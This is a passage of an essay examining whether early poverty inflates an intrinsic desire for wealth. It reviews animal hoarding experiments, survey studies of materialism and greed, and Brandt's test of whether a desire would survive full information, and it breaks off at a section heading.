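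In the best-known experiment, published in 1941, J. McV. Hunt interfered with the feeding of infant rats and measured how much they hoarded as adults. He published a follow-up with three colleagues in 1947. Bentley reports that the early frustration increased adult hoarding in both studies. Older rats have also been found to hoard more than younger ones. This could be because an instinct takes time to mature, but Bentley thinks that explanation is doubtful if early feeding experience makes a difference.

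Two further experiments, both published in 1951, had conflicting results. Albino and Long found that frustration over food increased hoarding, but McKelvey and Marx, who deprived infant rats of food and water, found no effect. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues, who also cite McCord (2007) as finding an increase, conclude that the relationship needs more research. McKelvey and Marx may have used too few animals or too mild a deprivation to detect an effect, so their single negative result does not cancel the several positive ones. But it does mean early hunger does not reliably produce adult hoarders.

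Early scarcity may even weaken a desire. Logan lists a 1982 experiment in which undernourishment during suckling reduced later hoarding, while undernourishment after weaning did not. If the result is right, "early deprivation" is too broad a description, because its effect on an animal may depend on when it happens.

Early hunger also doesn't seem to make rats want food more in every way. Marx (1952) found that rats he had deprived in infancy ate faster as adults when they were hungry, but only temporarily. In a 1992 experiment that Logan also lists, adult rats ate the same amount whether they had been well or poorly nourished before weaning. So hoarding may have been a measure unusually likely to show an effect.

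In 1954, Beach and Jaynes surveyed research on early experience in *Effects of Early Experience Upon The Behavior of Animals* and called much of it "equivocal and of undetermined reliability". They thought early life might affect an adult animal in several ways, including through habits that persist. So a rat that learned to carry food home when young might keep doing so without wanting the food more than other rats do, just as the woman might save from habit.

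### Present hunger and past hunger

Hungry animals hoard more, whatever happened to them when they were young. To find a lasting effect of early hunger, an experimenter therefore has to compare animals that are equally hungry now. There are four groups to consider:

| | Full when tested | Hungry when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Well fed in infancy | A | B |
| Hungry in infancy | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average number of pellets that a group hoards, then:

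effect of present hunger = B − A

lasting effect of early hunger, in full animals = C − A

lasting effect of early hunger, in hungry animals = D − B

The last two can differ. Suppose A and C are both 5, B is 20 and D is 40. Early hunger then makes no difference to full animals but doubles the hoarding of hungry ones. The financially secure woman is like the animals in group C, because she is no longer poor. If early hunger affected only animals that were hungry again, the animals would be a good model for someone who panics when she loses her job at fifty, but not for someone who wants more wealth when she already has plenty.

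This is a serious difficulty, because experimenters often make their rats hungry before testing them. Guerra explains that they do this to make sure the rats hoard at all. According to Logan's summary of an experiment by Wolfe (1939), an inadequate diet during rearing increased hoarding "esp w/hunger", which suggests that present hunger mattered there too.

Bentley also worries that Wolfe's rats may have hoarded because they were still hungry. Wolfe gave one group milk, lettuce and cod liver oil in addition to ordinary pellets, and these rats hoarded an average of only 0.9 pellets. Other rats, which received just enough ordinary pellets to maintain their weight, hoarded an average of 47.6. Bentley points out that young rats should be growing, so a diet that only maintains their weight leaves them short of food.

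The evidence about present hunger on its own is better. Stamm reports that rats with a constant supply of food keep hoarding at a high rate for several days, then hoard much less. Bentley describes an experiment by Gross and Cohn (1954), who kept rats short of vitamin B for five weeks or more until they hoarded more of the normal food. After about seven weeks back on a normal diet, all twelve rats hoarded significantly less normal food than at the end of the shortage.

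This pattern counts against treating the woman's desire as an ordinary effect of shortage, since such effects usually shrink once the shortage ends. But they do not always disappear. Stamm also found that when he deprived his rats again, they immediately resumed hoarding at their old rate, although they had taken days to start the first time. This may be only because they already knew the alley, but it is also possible that a tendency to hoard can lie dormant until the next shortage.

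### From food to wealth

Even if early hunger did make rats hoard more food later, when they were well fed, a poor child might not grow up to want more wealth. Rats tend to hoard what they are short of. When experimenters deprived rats of water instead of food, the rats collected wet cotton. By analogy, a child who went hungry might grow up to stockpile food but have no special interest in money. Unlike food or water, money can relieve almost any shortage, so children who lacked different things could all become attached to it. But this is an argument about how people might learn, and the rat experiments do not provide evidence for it.

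The body also limits the desire for food in a way that it does not limit the desire for wealth. In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, hamsters with limited access to food hoarded more of it, and the lighter they were, the more they hoarded. An animal that regains its weight loses one of its reasons to hoard. The woman has no similar bodily signal that she has saved enough. An attachment to money might therefore last longer than an attachment to food, but we would need evidence from people to know.

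It is also unclear what hoarding animals want. Miller and Postman (1946) found that rats did not resist when others stole from their hoards, and took this as a sign that rats want to gather a hoard rather than to have one. Hamsters may be different, since emptying or refilling a hamster's hoard could change how much it hoarded. The same distinction applies to people. A woman who loves saving and a woman who loves being wealthy may behave identically for years, but if each won a fortune, the first might be disappointed that she no longer needed to save.

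Inherited differences complicate matters further. Stamm tested three strains of rats under the same conditions and found that one hoarded a median of 47 pellets per test and another only 7. In people, Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite a twin study in which genes accounted for half the variation in compulsive hoarding. An experimenter can deal with such differences by comparing rats from the same litter, but children do not grow up poor at random. If the woman's parents were also unusually attached to money, she might have inherited or copied some of that attachment, and she could have wanted wealth just as much after a comfortable childhood.

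## Do people who grew up poor want wealth more?

Researchers have not shown that people who grew up poor want wealth more for its own sake. Some studies link hard childhoods to materialism or greed, but several larger ones find that people from richer homes are slightly greedier. The best evidence that hard times can change people's priorities for decades concerns hard times in young adulthood, not childhood. None of these researchers separated people who want wealth for itself from people who want what it buys.

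### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether childhood poverty inflates people's desire for wealth, researchers would have to measure how much people want wealth for itself. Asking whether they would like to be rich isn't enough, because a financially secure person and someone behind on her rent would both say yes. Researchers could adapt Brandt's test and ask how much people would still want more money if they expected never to spend it and nobody else would know they had it.

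Researchers would also need a record of each person's childhood made at the time, because a woman who cares a great deal about money may remember her childhood as poorer than it was.

People who grew up poor often have less money as adults, so they may want more simply because they need it. As with the hungry rats, researchers would therefore have to compare people who are equally financially secure now.

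Finally, comparing siblings would help researchers account for attitudes to money that run in families. If a father lost his business when one daughter was four and the other was seventeen, the younger one spent far more of her childhood poor. If younger siblings in such families usually wanted wealth more than older ones, and younger siblings in families that stayed comfortable did not, poverty would be the most likely explanation.

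### Generations raised in hardship

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed in 1971 that people who grow up insecure keep giving priority to material things. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) bases this on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people value most what they urgently need and are short of. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in, and change little afterwards. Together they predict that someone like the woman will go on caring about material security long after she has it.

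Inglehart used surveys that asked people to choose between goals for their country. He counted those who chose goals such as fighting rising prices and maintaining order as materialists, and those who chose goals such as protecting free speech as post-materialists. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists were slightly more numerous. People might simply become more materialist with age, so Inglehart followed the same generations until 2006 and found no overall tendency for them to do so.

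This is good evidence of a lasting difference between generations, but not of a difference in how much they want wealth. People can want their government to fight inflation without wanting to be rich, and people who love money may care more about free speech than about crime. The generations also differed in many ways besides poverty, including how long they had stayed at school.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, tested the theory on surveys from eight West European countries between 1973 and 1984, and on a later survey of the European part of the Soviet Union. After they controlled for education and the state of the economy at the time of each survey, economic conditions in people's youth made no significant difference to their answers, and education explained why younger generations were more post-materialist. However, children from prosperous homes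 tend to stay at school longer, so controlling for education may have removed part of the effect they were looking for. Even so, Inglehart attributed the effect to lingering insecurity, not to schooling.

Critics also object that Inglehart can explain away awkward results. When surveys found many post-materialists in poor communist countries, he replied that secure jobs and cheap food had made people there feel safe. The reply may be correct, but researchers need to measure how safe people felt separately from the values they later held. If they infer the feeling from the values, no result can count against the theory.

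*Macroeconomic Conditions When Young Shape Job Preferences for Life* (Cotofan, Cassar and colleagues, 2020), a better-designed study of economy-wide conditions, used surveys of about 19,000 Americans conducted between 1973 and 2014. Respondents ranked five features of a job, including a high income and work that feels important. The study compared these rankings with the average income in each person's home region when they were between 18 and 25.

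Throughout their careers, people who had been young when their region was poorer gave a high income a higher ranking. Regional income one standard deviation lower raised the ranking by 0.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.12 of a standard deviation. This effect is small, though about as large as that of being unemployed. It remained after the researchers controlled for current household income, education, and household income at age 16.

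This study meets more of the requirements than any other. The researchers took regional incomes from official statistics, so nobody's memory could distort them, and a person's genes cannot cause a regional slump. But the effect came from conditions in early adulthood, and conditions at other ages mattered much less or not at all. The effect was also no stronger for people from poorer homes, though one might expect it to be if childhood poverty had made them more sensitive to bad times. And someone who ranks income first may want it as a means to something else, such as paying her children's school fees.

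Work by Tim Kasser and Jean Twenge suggests that the important years come earlier. According to Knox College, they found that American pupils in their last year of school were more materialistic if society had been less stable during their middle childhood and early adolescence, as measured by unemployment, divorce and similar indicators. Materialism also rose with spending on advertising. They compared year groups, so their findings do not show whether the materialistic pupils were the ones whose own parents had lost their jobs.

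### Hard childhoods and materialism

Studies of individuals can answer that question better. In *The Relations of Maternal and Social Environments*, Kasser, Ryan and colleagues (1995) studied a varied group of 18-year-olds, using several methods and more than one informant. Those who rated financial success highly compared with other goals had grown up in less advantageous circumstances. Their mothers were also less nurturing and particularly wanted them to succeed financially.

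The result fits the idea that poverty makes people want money, but the teenagers may instead have been making up for a lack of affection, or may have learned from their mothers that money matters. At 18, they had also barely left childhood, and if their families were still short of money, they had good practical reasons to want more of it. To see whether the desire lasts after the need has gone, we would have to ask them again at fifty, once some had become financially comfortable.

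Ahuvia and Wong (2002), in *Personality and Values Based Materialism*, measured the feeling of deprivation that Inglehart had only inferred. They asked 287 American students how well off they had felt up to age 12 and from 13 to 18. They then measured the students' materialism on two scales, one for materialism as a set of personality traits (envy, possessiveness and a lack of generosity) and one for materialism as a set of values, such as judging success by what people own.

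Remembered deprivation predicted the personality traits, with a coefficient of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.07. Its coefficient for the values was 0.09, too small to rule out chance. The two coefficients did not differ significantly from each other, so this study does not establish that deprivation makes people envious without changing what they value. The attitudes of family and friends predicted both kinds of materialism, with coefficients of 0.18 for the traits and 0.38 for the values. For the values at least, what the students had learned from other people seems to have mattered more than deprivation.

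Neither scale measures an intrinsic desire for wealth. One measures envy, which is a reaction to what other people have. Some items on the other, the values scale, ask whether the person would be happier if she could afford more things, and someone who agrees may want money only as a means to happiness. The students' memories were also inconsistent. When Ahuvia and Wong asked 50 people the same questions about deprivation twice, six weeks apart, their answers correlated at only 0.65 for childhood and 0.54 for the teenage years.

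The more recent *From Childhood Wounds to Adult Desires* (2026) reports on 443 Poles aged 20 to 25, who described how they had been treated between the ages of 7 and 9. Those who remembered maltreatment tended to be more materialistic, and low self-esteem seemed to explain part of the link. This supports the suggestion that money can make up for other things a child lacked. But it does not settle whether people who grew up poor want wealth more, because maltreatment also happens in rich families and all the information about childhood came from memory.

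Wei and Guo (2026), in *Materialism Profiles Across Levels of Subjective Family Economic Status*, asked 1,641 Chinese vocational students how well off their families were and divided them into three groups by family status. The proportions of students with low, moderate and high materialism were similar across the three groups. If family poverty strongly increased materialism, the poorest group should have had a larger share of highly materialistic students. However, the question was about the family's present position, and some families may have been poorer or richer when the students were small.

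### Richer childhoods and greed

Other researchers have studied greed, meaning dissatisfaction with what one has and a desire for more. Liu (2019), in *Data for: Scarcity or luxury*, set out the competing hypotheses that growing up poor makes people greedier and that growing up rich does.

*Further tests of the scarcity and luxury hypotheses in dispositional greed* (Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2021) describes earlier work on this question and adds two large surveys. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

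| Sample | Childhood that went with more greed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers (Krekels) | Less financial support | 0.21 |
| 364 Chinese college students (Chen) | Less predictable, or with less secure attachment to parents | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| 297 residents of Moscow (Poluektova) | Better off | 0.24 |
| 3,440 Chinese school pupils (Liu) | Better off, among only children | 0.04 |
| 2,367 Dutch adults (Hoyer) | Better off | 0.09 |
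| 999 American adults (Hoyer) | Better off | 0.24 |

Krekels tested 17 measures and found that six were related to greed. Chance alone would produce about one, so at least some of these relations are probably real, but the strongest was with how uncertain people felt about their lives at the time of the survey. Chen measured whether childhood was predictable, not whether it was poor. A family on a low but steady wage may give a child a more predictable life than a family that is rich one year and bankrupt the next. So unpredictability could make people greedier even if a low income does not.

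Participants in the four samples in the lower rows answered the same questions about childhood, such as whether their family usually had enough money and whether they had felt wealthy compared with other children at school. The greed scale includes the item "I always want more", which sounds like something the woman would say, but a person can also agree with it because she always wants more holidays or attention.

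The Dutch result probably reflects age. Older people in the survey remembered poorer childhoods (a correlation of −0.26 between age and childhood wealth) and were less greedy (−0.37). These two facts would make a rich childhood go with greed even if neither affected the other. We can estimate what remains among people of the same age by using the standard formula for a partial correlation:

(0.09 − 0.26 × 0.37) ÷ √[(1 − 0.26²) × (1 − 0.37²)] ≈ −0.01

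Almost no link between childhood wealth and greed remains in the sample as a whole. When Hoyer and colleagues divided the sample by age, they found that richer childhoods went with more greed among people aged 35 or younger, but not among older people. So there may be an effect in one generation that doesn't show up in the average.

Age can't explain the American result, because older Americans in the sample did not remember poorer childhoods. Present circumstances don't explain it either. The survey also asked people whether they now had enough money, and the same formula gives a correlation of about 0.22 between childhood wealth and greed among people who were equally comfortable at the time. This comparison is close to the one we need for the woman, and it counts against the view that poverty made her want more. But the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in greed,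 and it relies on childhood memories from people whose average age was in the thirties.

A smaller survey in *Anticipated scarcity and stockpiling during the COVID-19 pandemic* supports the same conclusion. On a five-point scale of materialism, 109 people who grew up poorer averaged 2.46 and 82 who grew up wealthier averaged 2.69, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

These results do not rule out that early poverty inflates some people's desires. Children used to luxury may grow up wanting to keep it, as in the earlier case of the businessman who lost a fortune. If luxury usually strengthens the desire for money more than poverty does, people from rich homes will want money more on average, even if poverty has strengthened the desire in some people from poor homes. But if childhood poverty were a powerful and general cause of wanting more, the effect should show up in samples of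 this size.

### Having more now

The woman was once poor but is now rich, and her present wealth might be making her want more. Wang, Jetten and Steffens investigated this in *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020), which Wang summarises for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They asked over 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I would like to be wealthy". People with higher incomes, and people who placed themselves in a higher social class, wanted wealth more. The researchers found the same pattern in survey data from more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

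People who want wealth more may be more likely to get it. To test whether wealth itself increases the desire, the researchers asked people to imagine starting a new life in an invented society called Bimboola. They randomly assigned each person to be wealthy or less wealthy, and let them choose a house, a car and a holiday to match. The wealthy group then reported a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more strongly that their wealth defined who they were, which the researchers think explains the difference.

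The experiments suggest a rival explanation of the woman's desire, though a few minutes of imaginary wealth may not have the same effect as thirty years of real wealth. If money became part of how she sees herself only after she had plenty of it, her desire might have been just as strong had she grown up comfortably, in which case early poverty didn't inflate it.

The findings also show why present income can mislead researchers in either direction. If having less money makes people want less, adults who are still poor may report a weak desire for wealth even if childhood poverty strengthened it. A survey that ignored present income would then miss that effect. Wang and his colleagues did not set out to study childhood, so their results neither support nor refute the claim that early poverty inflates desires.

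The same three researchers later examined economic inequality in *Restless in an Unequal World* (2023). Lubag (2024) reports in *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* that they led some participants to see their society as more unequal than other participants did, and also compared 73 countries. Greater inequality went with a stronger desire for wealth and status in all classes. Poorer people seemed to want to improve their lives, while richer people wanted to keep or raise their position relative to others.

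Researchers could therefore mistake the effects of inequality for those of poverty. A child who is poor among rich neighbours experiences both, and may come to want wealth because of the comparison rather than the shortage. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare equally poor children in more and less equal places. The experiments changed only what adults thought at the time, so they do not show whether growing up with inequality has a lasting effect.

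Most people do not seem to have an insatiable desire for money. Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 2,000 people in one study and nearly 6,000 in another to imagine their ideal lives, then choose between lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that many chose between $1 million and $10 million. Only a minority chose the largest prize. In the first study, the share was 32% in the United States and 8% in China, and in the second it ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. The share did not vary by class.

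Someone can like the idea of having a lot of money without wanting it strongly. Baber, for example, would like limitless wealth but turns down extra teaching. People who chose the largest prize were also more likely to say they would use it to address social problems, which is a reason to want money as a means. So these studies do not show how many people have an intrinsic desire for wealth, let alone an inflated one.

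### Risk and impatience

Some of the best-known experiments on childhood poverty concern risk and impatience. *When the Economy Falters, Do People Spend or Save?* (Griskevicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on how people respond to economic uncertainty. Under uncertainty, people who had poorer childhoods were more impulsive, took more risks and approached temptations more quickly than people who had richer ones. These differences did not appear in benign conditions.

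Someone who takes £100 today instead of £150 in three months ends up with less money, so this choice does not show that people who grew up poor want money more. She may need it now, or doubt that she will ever get the £150. If she cared only about becoming richer, and trusted the offer, she would wait.

Risky choices do not measure the strength of the desire either. Suppose the woman can have £50 for certain or toss a coin for £120. Let u(x) stand for how much she wants x pounds. On the usual theory of such choices, she takes the certain £50 if

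u(50) > ½u(120) + ½u(0)

If poverty had made her want every sum three times as much, both sides of the comparison would triple and she would make the same choice. Poverty could change her choice by altering how quickly additional pounds lose their appeal, but so could a taste for excitement, and we can't tell from the choice alone which it was.

Even if we set this problem aside, we can learn little about a woman who feels secure from differences that appear only under threat. The same would be true of hoarding that returns only with hunger.

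Later researchers have also had difficulty reproducing an earlier experiment of this kind. In 2011, Griskevicius and other colleagues reported that, in a test of 71 students, reminders of death made those from poorer childhoods more willing to take risks and less patient. Gladstone, Lehman and Decker registered their predictions and methods in advance, then repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 American adults. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*.

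Some participants read an article about violence and death, and others read about someone losing their keys. After the frightening article, people from poorer childhoods took slightly more risks, but they differed from people with richer childhoods by less than one risky choice out of seven. The researchers found no effect on patience in the whole sample, though younger people showed a slight tendency in the predicted direction. The replication used reminders of death rather than economic trouble, so it does not directly test the 2013 experiments, but its results make it unwise to assume that effects of this kind are large.

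Related work casts some doubt on whether people who grow up poor generally seek financial safety. Mittal (2016), in *Influence of Childhood Environments on Consumer Behavior*, found that people from poorer childhoods were usually less interested in health insurance than people from richer ones, especially when they felt financially threatened. Their present ability to afford it did not explain the difference, but when Mittal told people how common an illness was, those from poorer childhoods became more interested than those from richer ones. Their wish for protection seems to have depended on how likely they thought they were to fall ill, so it may not have been a standing desire for security.

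In *Unpredictable indulgence*, Hinman (2026) expected people with deprived and unpredictable childhoods to want to show off expensive goods, and people with easier childhoods to want to save. When participants faced an economic threat, less deprived people did save more, as long as their childhoods had also been predictable. We would expect the opposite if early poverty usually produced careful savers like the woman.

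### How strong is the causal claim?

It is still plausible that early poverty can strengthen an intrinsic desire for wealth. Association could work in the way Mill described, and the study of regional incomes by Cotofan and colleagues shows that economic conditions can affect people's priorities long after those conditions have passed. But an effect of conditions at age 20 is weak evidence of an effect at age 8, and the findings from direct comparisons of childhoods conflict even on the direction of the effect. Research has therefore not shown where the woman's love of money comes from.

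An average might also hide opposite effects. Ahuvia and Wong point out that a child who feels deprived may decide to become rich, or may decide that money she cannot easily get is not worth having. The second child would resemble Elster's fox. If poverty raised the desire for wealth by 4 points in one child out of three and lowered it by 2 in each of the others, the average change would be zero, even though one child had an inflated desire. Researchers could also test whether desires for wealth vary more among people who grew up poor, not just whether they are stronger on average.

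In an individual case, comparing the person with relatives may be more useful than surveys. If the woman's older sister left home before the family became poor and has never cared much about money, it is a little more likely that poverty inflated the woman's desire. If the sisters and their rich cousins all love money, family temperament or upbringing is a better explanation. Neither comparison would show that the excess was exactly 4.

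We do not know whether, on Brandt's test, people who grew up poor and are now secure would want wealth more than others do. This untested question matters most to Brandt's critics and defenders. Researchers could begin by trying the test on siblings whose family's finances changed while they were growing up, in a country that keeps good records of household income.

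## Would the desire survive full information?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or a badly chosen means. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) quote his remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. If Hume was right, the woman's intrinsic desire for wealth is not irrational, however she came by it.

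Brandt thought that we could criticise even an intrinsic desire by asking what would happen to it if the person thought hard about the facts. He called this kind of thinking "cognitive psychotherapy", though it is not a clinical treatment. In his 1970 paper "Rational Desires", he counted an intrinsic desire as irrational if it would not survive in a person who was vividly aware of things she could know, and as rational otherwise. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he added that a desire is also rational if cognitive psychotherapy would produce it.

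Sennett quotes Brandt to make clear that calling a desire rational does not imply that people who lack it are irrational. Even if the woman's love of money passes the test, a friend who cares nothing for money need not be making a mistake.

### What she would have to think about

The test uses only information that is available and relevant. Information is available to a person if she could in theory get it through the science of her time. The woman could use today's life tables to estimate how long her pension must last, but she couldn't use a medical discovery that nobody will make until 2080. Information is relevant if thinking about it would change the desire.

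This limits what she can tell herself about her childhood. She can remember the cold flat and the coin meter, but she can't treat it as established that the cold flat made her love money, because research has not shown that poverty generally has this effect, and nobody has shown that it did in her case. At most she can tell herself that it may have. MIT OpenCourseWare asks why Brandt allows only what science has established so far, rather than everything that is true. One answer is that she can't think about a truth that nobody knows. Some philosophers use a different test, based on what a much better informed version of her would want.

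She must also think about the facts "in an ideally vivid way". She has to be alert, picture them in detail and have no doubt that they are true, and she may have to do this many times. For example, she would have to picture her pension payments arriving when she is eighty, what they would buy and how much would be left, and do so again on other days. Reading her pension statement once, late at night and half suspecting a mistake, would not be enough.

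According to Sennett, Brandt also excludes influence from the prestige of another person, evaluative language, outside rewards or punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. So the woman's doctor can tell her how long she is likely to live, but he cannot use his standing to persuade her. Her brother can tell her that she has three times as much money as he has, but not that she is greedy, and nobody can pay her to care less about money.

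Sennett explains that Brandt wanted to exclude anything that could bring values into the process. If the woman stopped wanting wealth after a priest she admired had called it sinful, we would not know whether the facts or the priest had changed her mind.

### How thinking could weaken a desire

Brandt's test relies on a theory of how people learn to want things. In his summary of a later paper, "The Rational Criticism of Preferences" (printed in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences*, 1998), he says that people come to want a type of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events in the past. He treats hunger and thirst differently, because they depend on chemical imbalances in the body. Thinking about the facts may therefore weaken a learned taste for lemonade, but it will not stop a thirsty person from needing a drink.

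In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes three ways to unlearn a desire:

- In counterconditioning, something unpleasant takes the place of the pleasant thing that used to accompany the object.
- In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops accompanying the object, and the attraction gradually fades.
- In discrimination, the person reminds herself how the object differs from similar things.

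Piper considers discrimination the most important process for Brandt's argument. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, her chapter on his theory, gives the example of a baby who learns to associate condensed milk with being looked after. As an adult, he craves condensed milk so much that he neglects his friends, who could give him the comfort he needs. Brandt would call the craving irrational because it treats milk as the only source of comfort. To weaken it, the man could keep reminding himself that milk and affection are different things, and that he can have affection without milk.

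The woman could do something similar. When she was eight, a coin in the meter warmed the room within minutes. Now that she is sixty, another thousand pounds makes the room no warmer. She would picture both scenes, notice the difference, and do it again the next day.

This could affect her desire even though she already knows that her heating does not depend on her next thousand pounds, because people can know a fact without its having much effect on them. A man bitten by a dog as a child may know that most dogs are gentle and still back away from them. Brandt proposes that the man call to mind what he already believes, so often and so vividly that the fear fades.

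Whether this would work on a love of money that has lasted fifty years is a question for psychologists. Brandt describes reflection as a kind of verbal self-stimulation, but Piper thinks this idea is too undeveloped to show that reflection would have the effect he expects. She thinks he would need to explain how words connect with emotion, desire and memory.

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt lists four kinds of desire that facts might correct. The examples here come from Piper's account of him.

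1. **False belief.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life. He then finds out that they care more about whether he is happy.
2. **Culture without experience.** Someone dislikes the idea of a low-prestige job because of advertising or the prejudices of people around her, though she has never tried it and might enjoy it.
3. **Untypical cases.** A dog once bit someone, and he now assumes that all dogs are likely to bite.
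4. **Early deprivation.** Someone wants wealth because she was poor as a child.

Hume could accept the criticism of the would-be stockbroker, who wants the job only to please his parents. Brandt needs cases in which learning the facts weakens an intrinsic desire, and desires inflated by early deprivation seem like promising examples.

But it is harder to identify the mistake in a desire that comes from deprivation. The stockbroker has a false belief, the job-seeker has no experience of the job, and the man who fears dogs has met an unusual dog. Tracing a desire to early deprivation explains its cause but doesn't show that it involves a mistake, since a child who goes without something may learn the truth about how much it matters.

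The most plausible answer is that deprivation gives people untypical experience. For ten years, every extra coin made a great difference to the girl's comfort. Her desire may have carried over into a life in which extra money makes very little difference. If so, she has made the same kind of mistake as the man who fears all dogs, and early deprivation is a common cause of that mistake rather than a separate kind. Brandt's later summary fits this reading. It lists seven defects that can expose a preference to criticism, including generalising from abnormal cases and failing to notice differences, but it does not mention deprivation.

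This answer depends on which experiences we regard as typical. If a woman was poor until she was forty and is now sixty, she has been poor for two thirds of her life, and her comfortable years are the unusual ones. She might still be wrong to value money now as she did then, but only because her situation has changed.

Brandt might point to another of the seven defects, the influence of temporary motivational states. People who shop for food while hungry often buy too much. Similarly, a cold child may want coins with an urgency that makes sense only while she is cold. This could explain how the woman's desire began, but it can't explain why she still has it, because her childhood ended long ago.

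Brandt's list shows where to look for desires that would fade, but a desire is not irrational merely because it is on it. A desire that came from deprivation is rational by his definition if it would not fade.

### Trying the test on the woman

The woman has to consider facts that favour her desire as well as facts that count against it. In a 1972 paper that Shope quotes, Brandt includes all the knowable facts that would tend "either to weaken or to strengthen the desire". A friend who reminded her only of discouraging facts would not be applying his test. She might picture the following:

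| What she pictures | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Her pension and savings would cover a long illness | Her desire for money as a means to safety, which is instrumental |
| A coin once warmed the flat, but another thousand pounds would not make her home warmer | The attachment she learned from relief |
| The last time her savings passed a round number, she was pleased for an hour | Any attraction that grew out of pleasure, which could weaken or strengthen |
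| She missed a friend's wedding to work an extra shift | Her willingness to pursue money, and perhaps its appeal, if she comes to associate it with the loss |
| Her mother praised her whenever she saved | An attraction that she learned from her mother's approval |
| A cousin lived comfortably on his savings after losing his job | Her desire for savings, which could grow stronger |
| Poverty may have made her want money more | Possibly nothing, depending on how she feels about her childhood |

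Some of these facts are mainly about what money does for her. If the pension figures reassure her and she then saves less, she may have lost only an instrumental desire. To find out whether her intrinsic desire has changed, she would have to repeat Brandt's earlier test, putting the consequences of having money out of mind and seeing how much she still wanted it.

Suppose that her intrinsic desire has a strength of 6 before she starts. Brandt's 1970 definition asks only whether the desire would survive. Later, in a reply that Piper quotes, he wrote that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". On this version:

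irrational part = strength before − strength after

The two versions can lead to different verdicts:

| Strength after the test | Would it survive? | How far would it shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No, so it is irrational | By 6, so all of it is irrational |
| 2 | Yes, so it is rational | By 4, so two thirds of it is irrational |
| 6 | Yes, so it is rational | Not at all, so it is rational |
| 8 | Yes, so it is rational | Not at all, so it is rational |

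The version of the test that allows degrees suits inflated desires better, because the dispute about them concerns only the excess. But the test may not remove exactly what poverty added. In the illustration, her desire has a strength of 6, and poverty added 4 of that. If thinking about the facts reduced her desire to 1, then 5 of the 6 would be irrational, including some that she would have had without the poverty. Reminding herself of the difference between money and what it buys could also weaken the ordinary attachment to money that Mill described.

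The test could also weaken the desires of people who were never poor. For the man who grew up rich, the desire for wealth might drop from strength 9 to 1. Brandt would probably welcome this, since he wanted to find mistaken desires wherever they came from. But a critic who objects specifically to the influence of poverty can't rely on the test to remove only that influence.

A partial drop matters in practice if it changes what she would choose. Suppose she wants a free weekend at strength 4 and wealth at strength 6. If her desire for wealth falls to 5, she will still give up the weekend for money, but if it falls to 2, she will keep the weekend.

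### Remembering poverty might strengthen the desire

Piper doubts that people who were poor would want wealth less after reflecting on their early poverty. They might congratulate themselves on how far they have come and want wealth even more. Or the desire might be so deeply embedded in their character that nothing would remove it.

Brandt could reply that self-congratulation involves praise, and that his test excludes evaluative language. Under that rule, the woman may tell herself that her family once had no money for heating and that she now owns her home, but not that she has done splendidly. This reply is insufficient, because she might feel proud as soon as she pictured the two homes, without saying anything to herself. If Brandt also excluded feelings aroused by the facts themselves, it would be hard to see why he wanted people to picture those facts vividly.

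Brandt would do better to accept that the facts could strengthen her desire, as his 1972 wording allows. Her desire would then be rational. He would have to give up any suggestion that desires that come from deprivation are generally mistaken, but he could keep his definition of a rational desire.

A more serious problem is that the woman can picture the same facts vividly in different ways. She could picture her move from the cold flat to her own home as a rescue, and feel that she can stop worrying about money. Or she could picture it as the first half of a climb, and feel that she should keep going. Both pictures could be accurate. If one would weaken her desire and the other would strengthen it, Brandt has to say which is ideally vivid. She could be alert, picture the details and have no doubts in either case, so those conditions do not settle this. She could try both pictures several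 times, in different orders. If the result still depended on the order, we should probably conclude that there is no definite answer about whether her desire is rational.

### Desires learned too early to change

Brandt accepted that people might learn some desires so firmly when young that no attempt to extinguish them would succeed. Sennett quotes him as saying, "By my definition these qualify as rational."

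The more deeply early deprivation has shaped a desire, the more likely the desire is to pass Brandt's test, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test against such desires. Suppose one person was poor from the age of ten and wants wealth at strength 6, but thinking about the facts would reduce this to 2. Another was poor from birth and wants wealth at strength 9, and no amount of thinking would change that. Brandt would find fault only with the first person's desire, although poverty may have affected the second person much more.

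The best defence of Brandt appeals to the purpose of criticism. Sennett, citing the philosopher Norman Daniels, reports that Brandt set two requirements for any ethical theory. Justification must rest on facts and logic alone, and a moral code must appeal to a person's actual or rational desires. If no fact would weaken the second person's love of money, nothing we say could bring her to see it as a mistake. Calling it irrational would be like telling someone who dislikes coriander that he is wrong about its taste.

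This defence works if "rational" means only that the facts would not change the desire. But Brandt also wants to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. A desire's persistence does not seem to be a reason to think that satisfying it would be good for someone. A critic can therefore accept that we cannot argue the person out of the desire and still deny that it is a reliable guide to her good.

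Daniels argues that Brandt can't consistently meet both of his own requirements. The person who was poor from birth gives some reason to suspect this. If Brandt appeals to her love of money, he appeals to a desire she has, but she has it because of how she grew up, not because facts and logic support it.

### Drinkers and compulsive eaters

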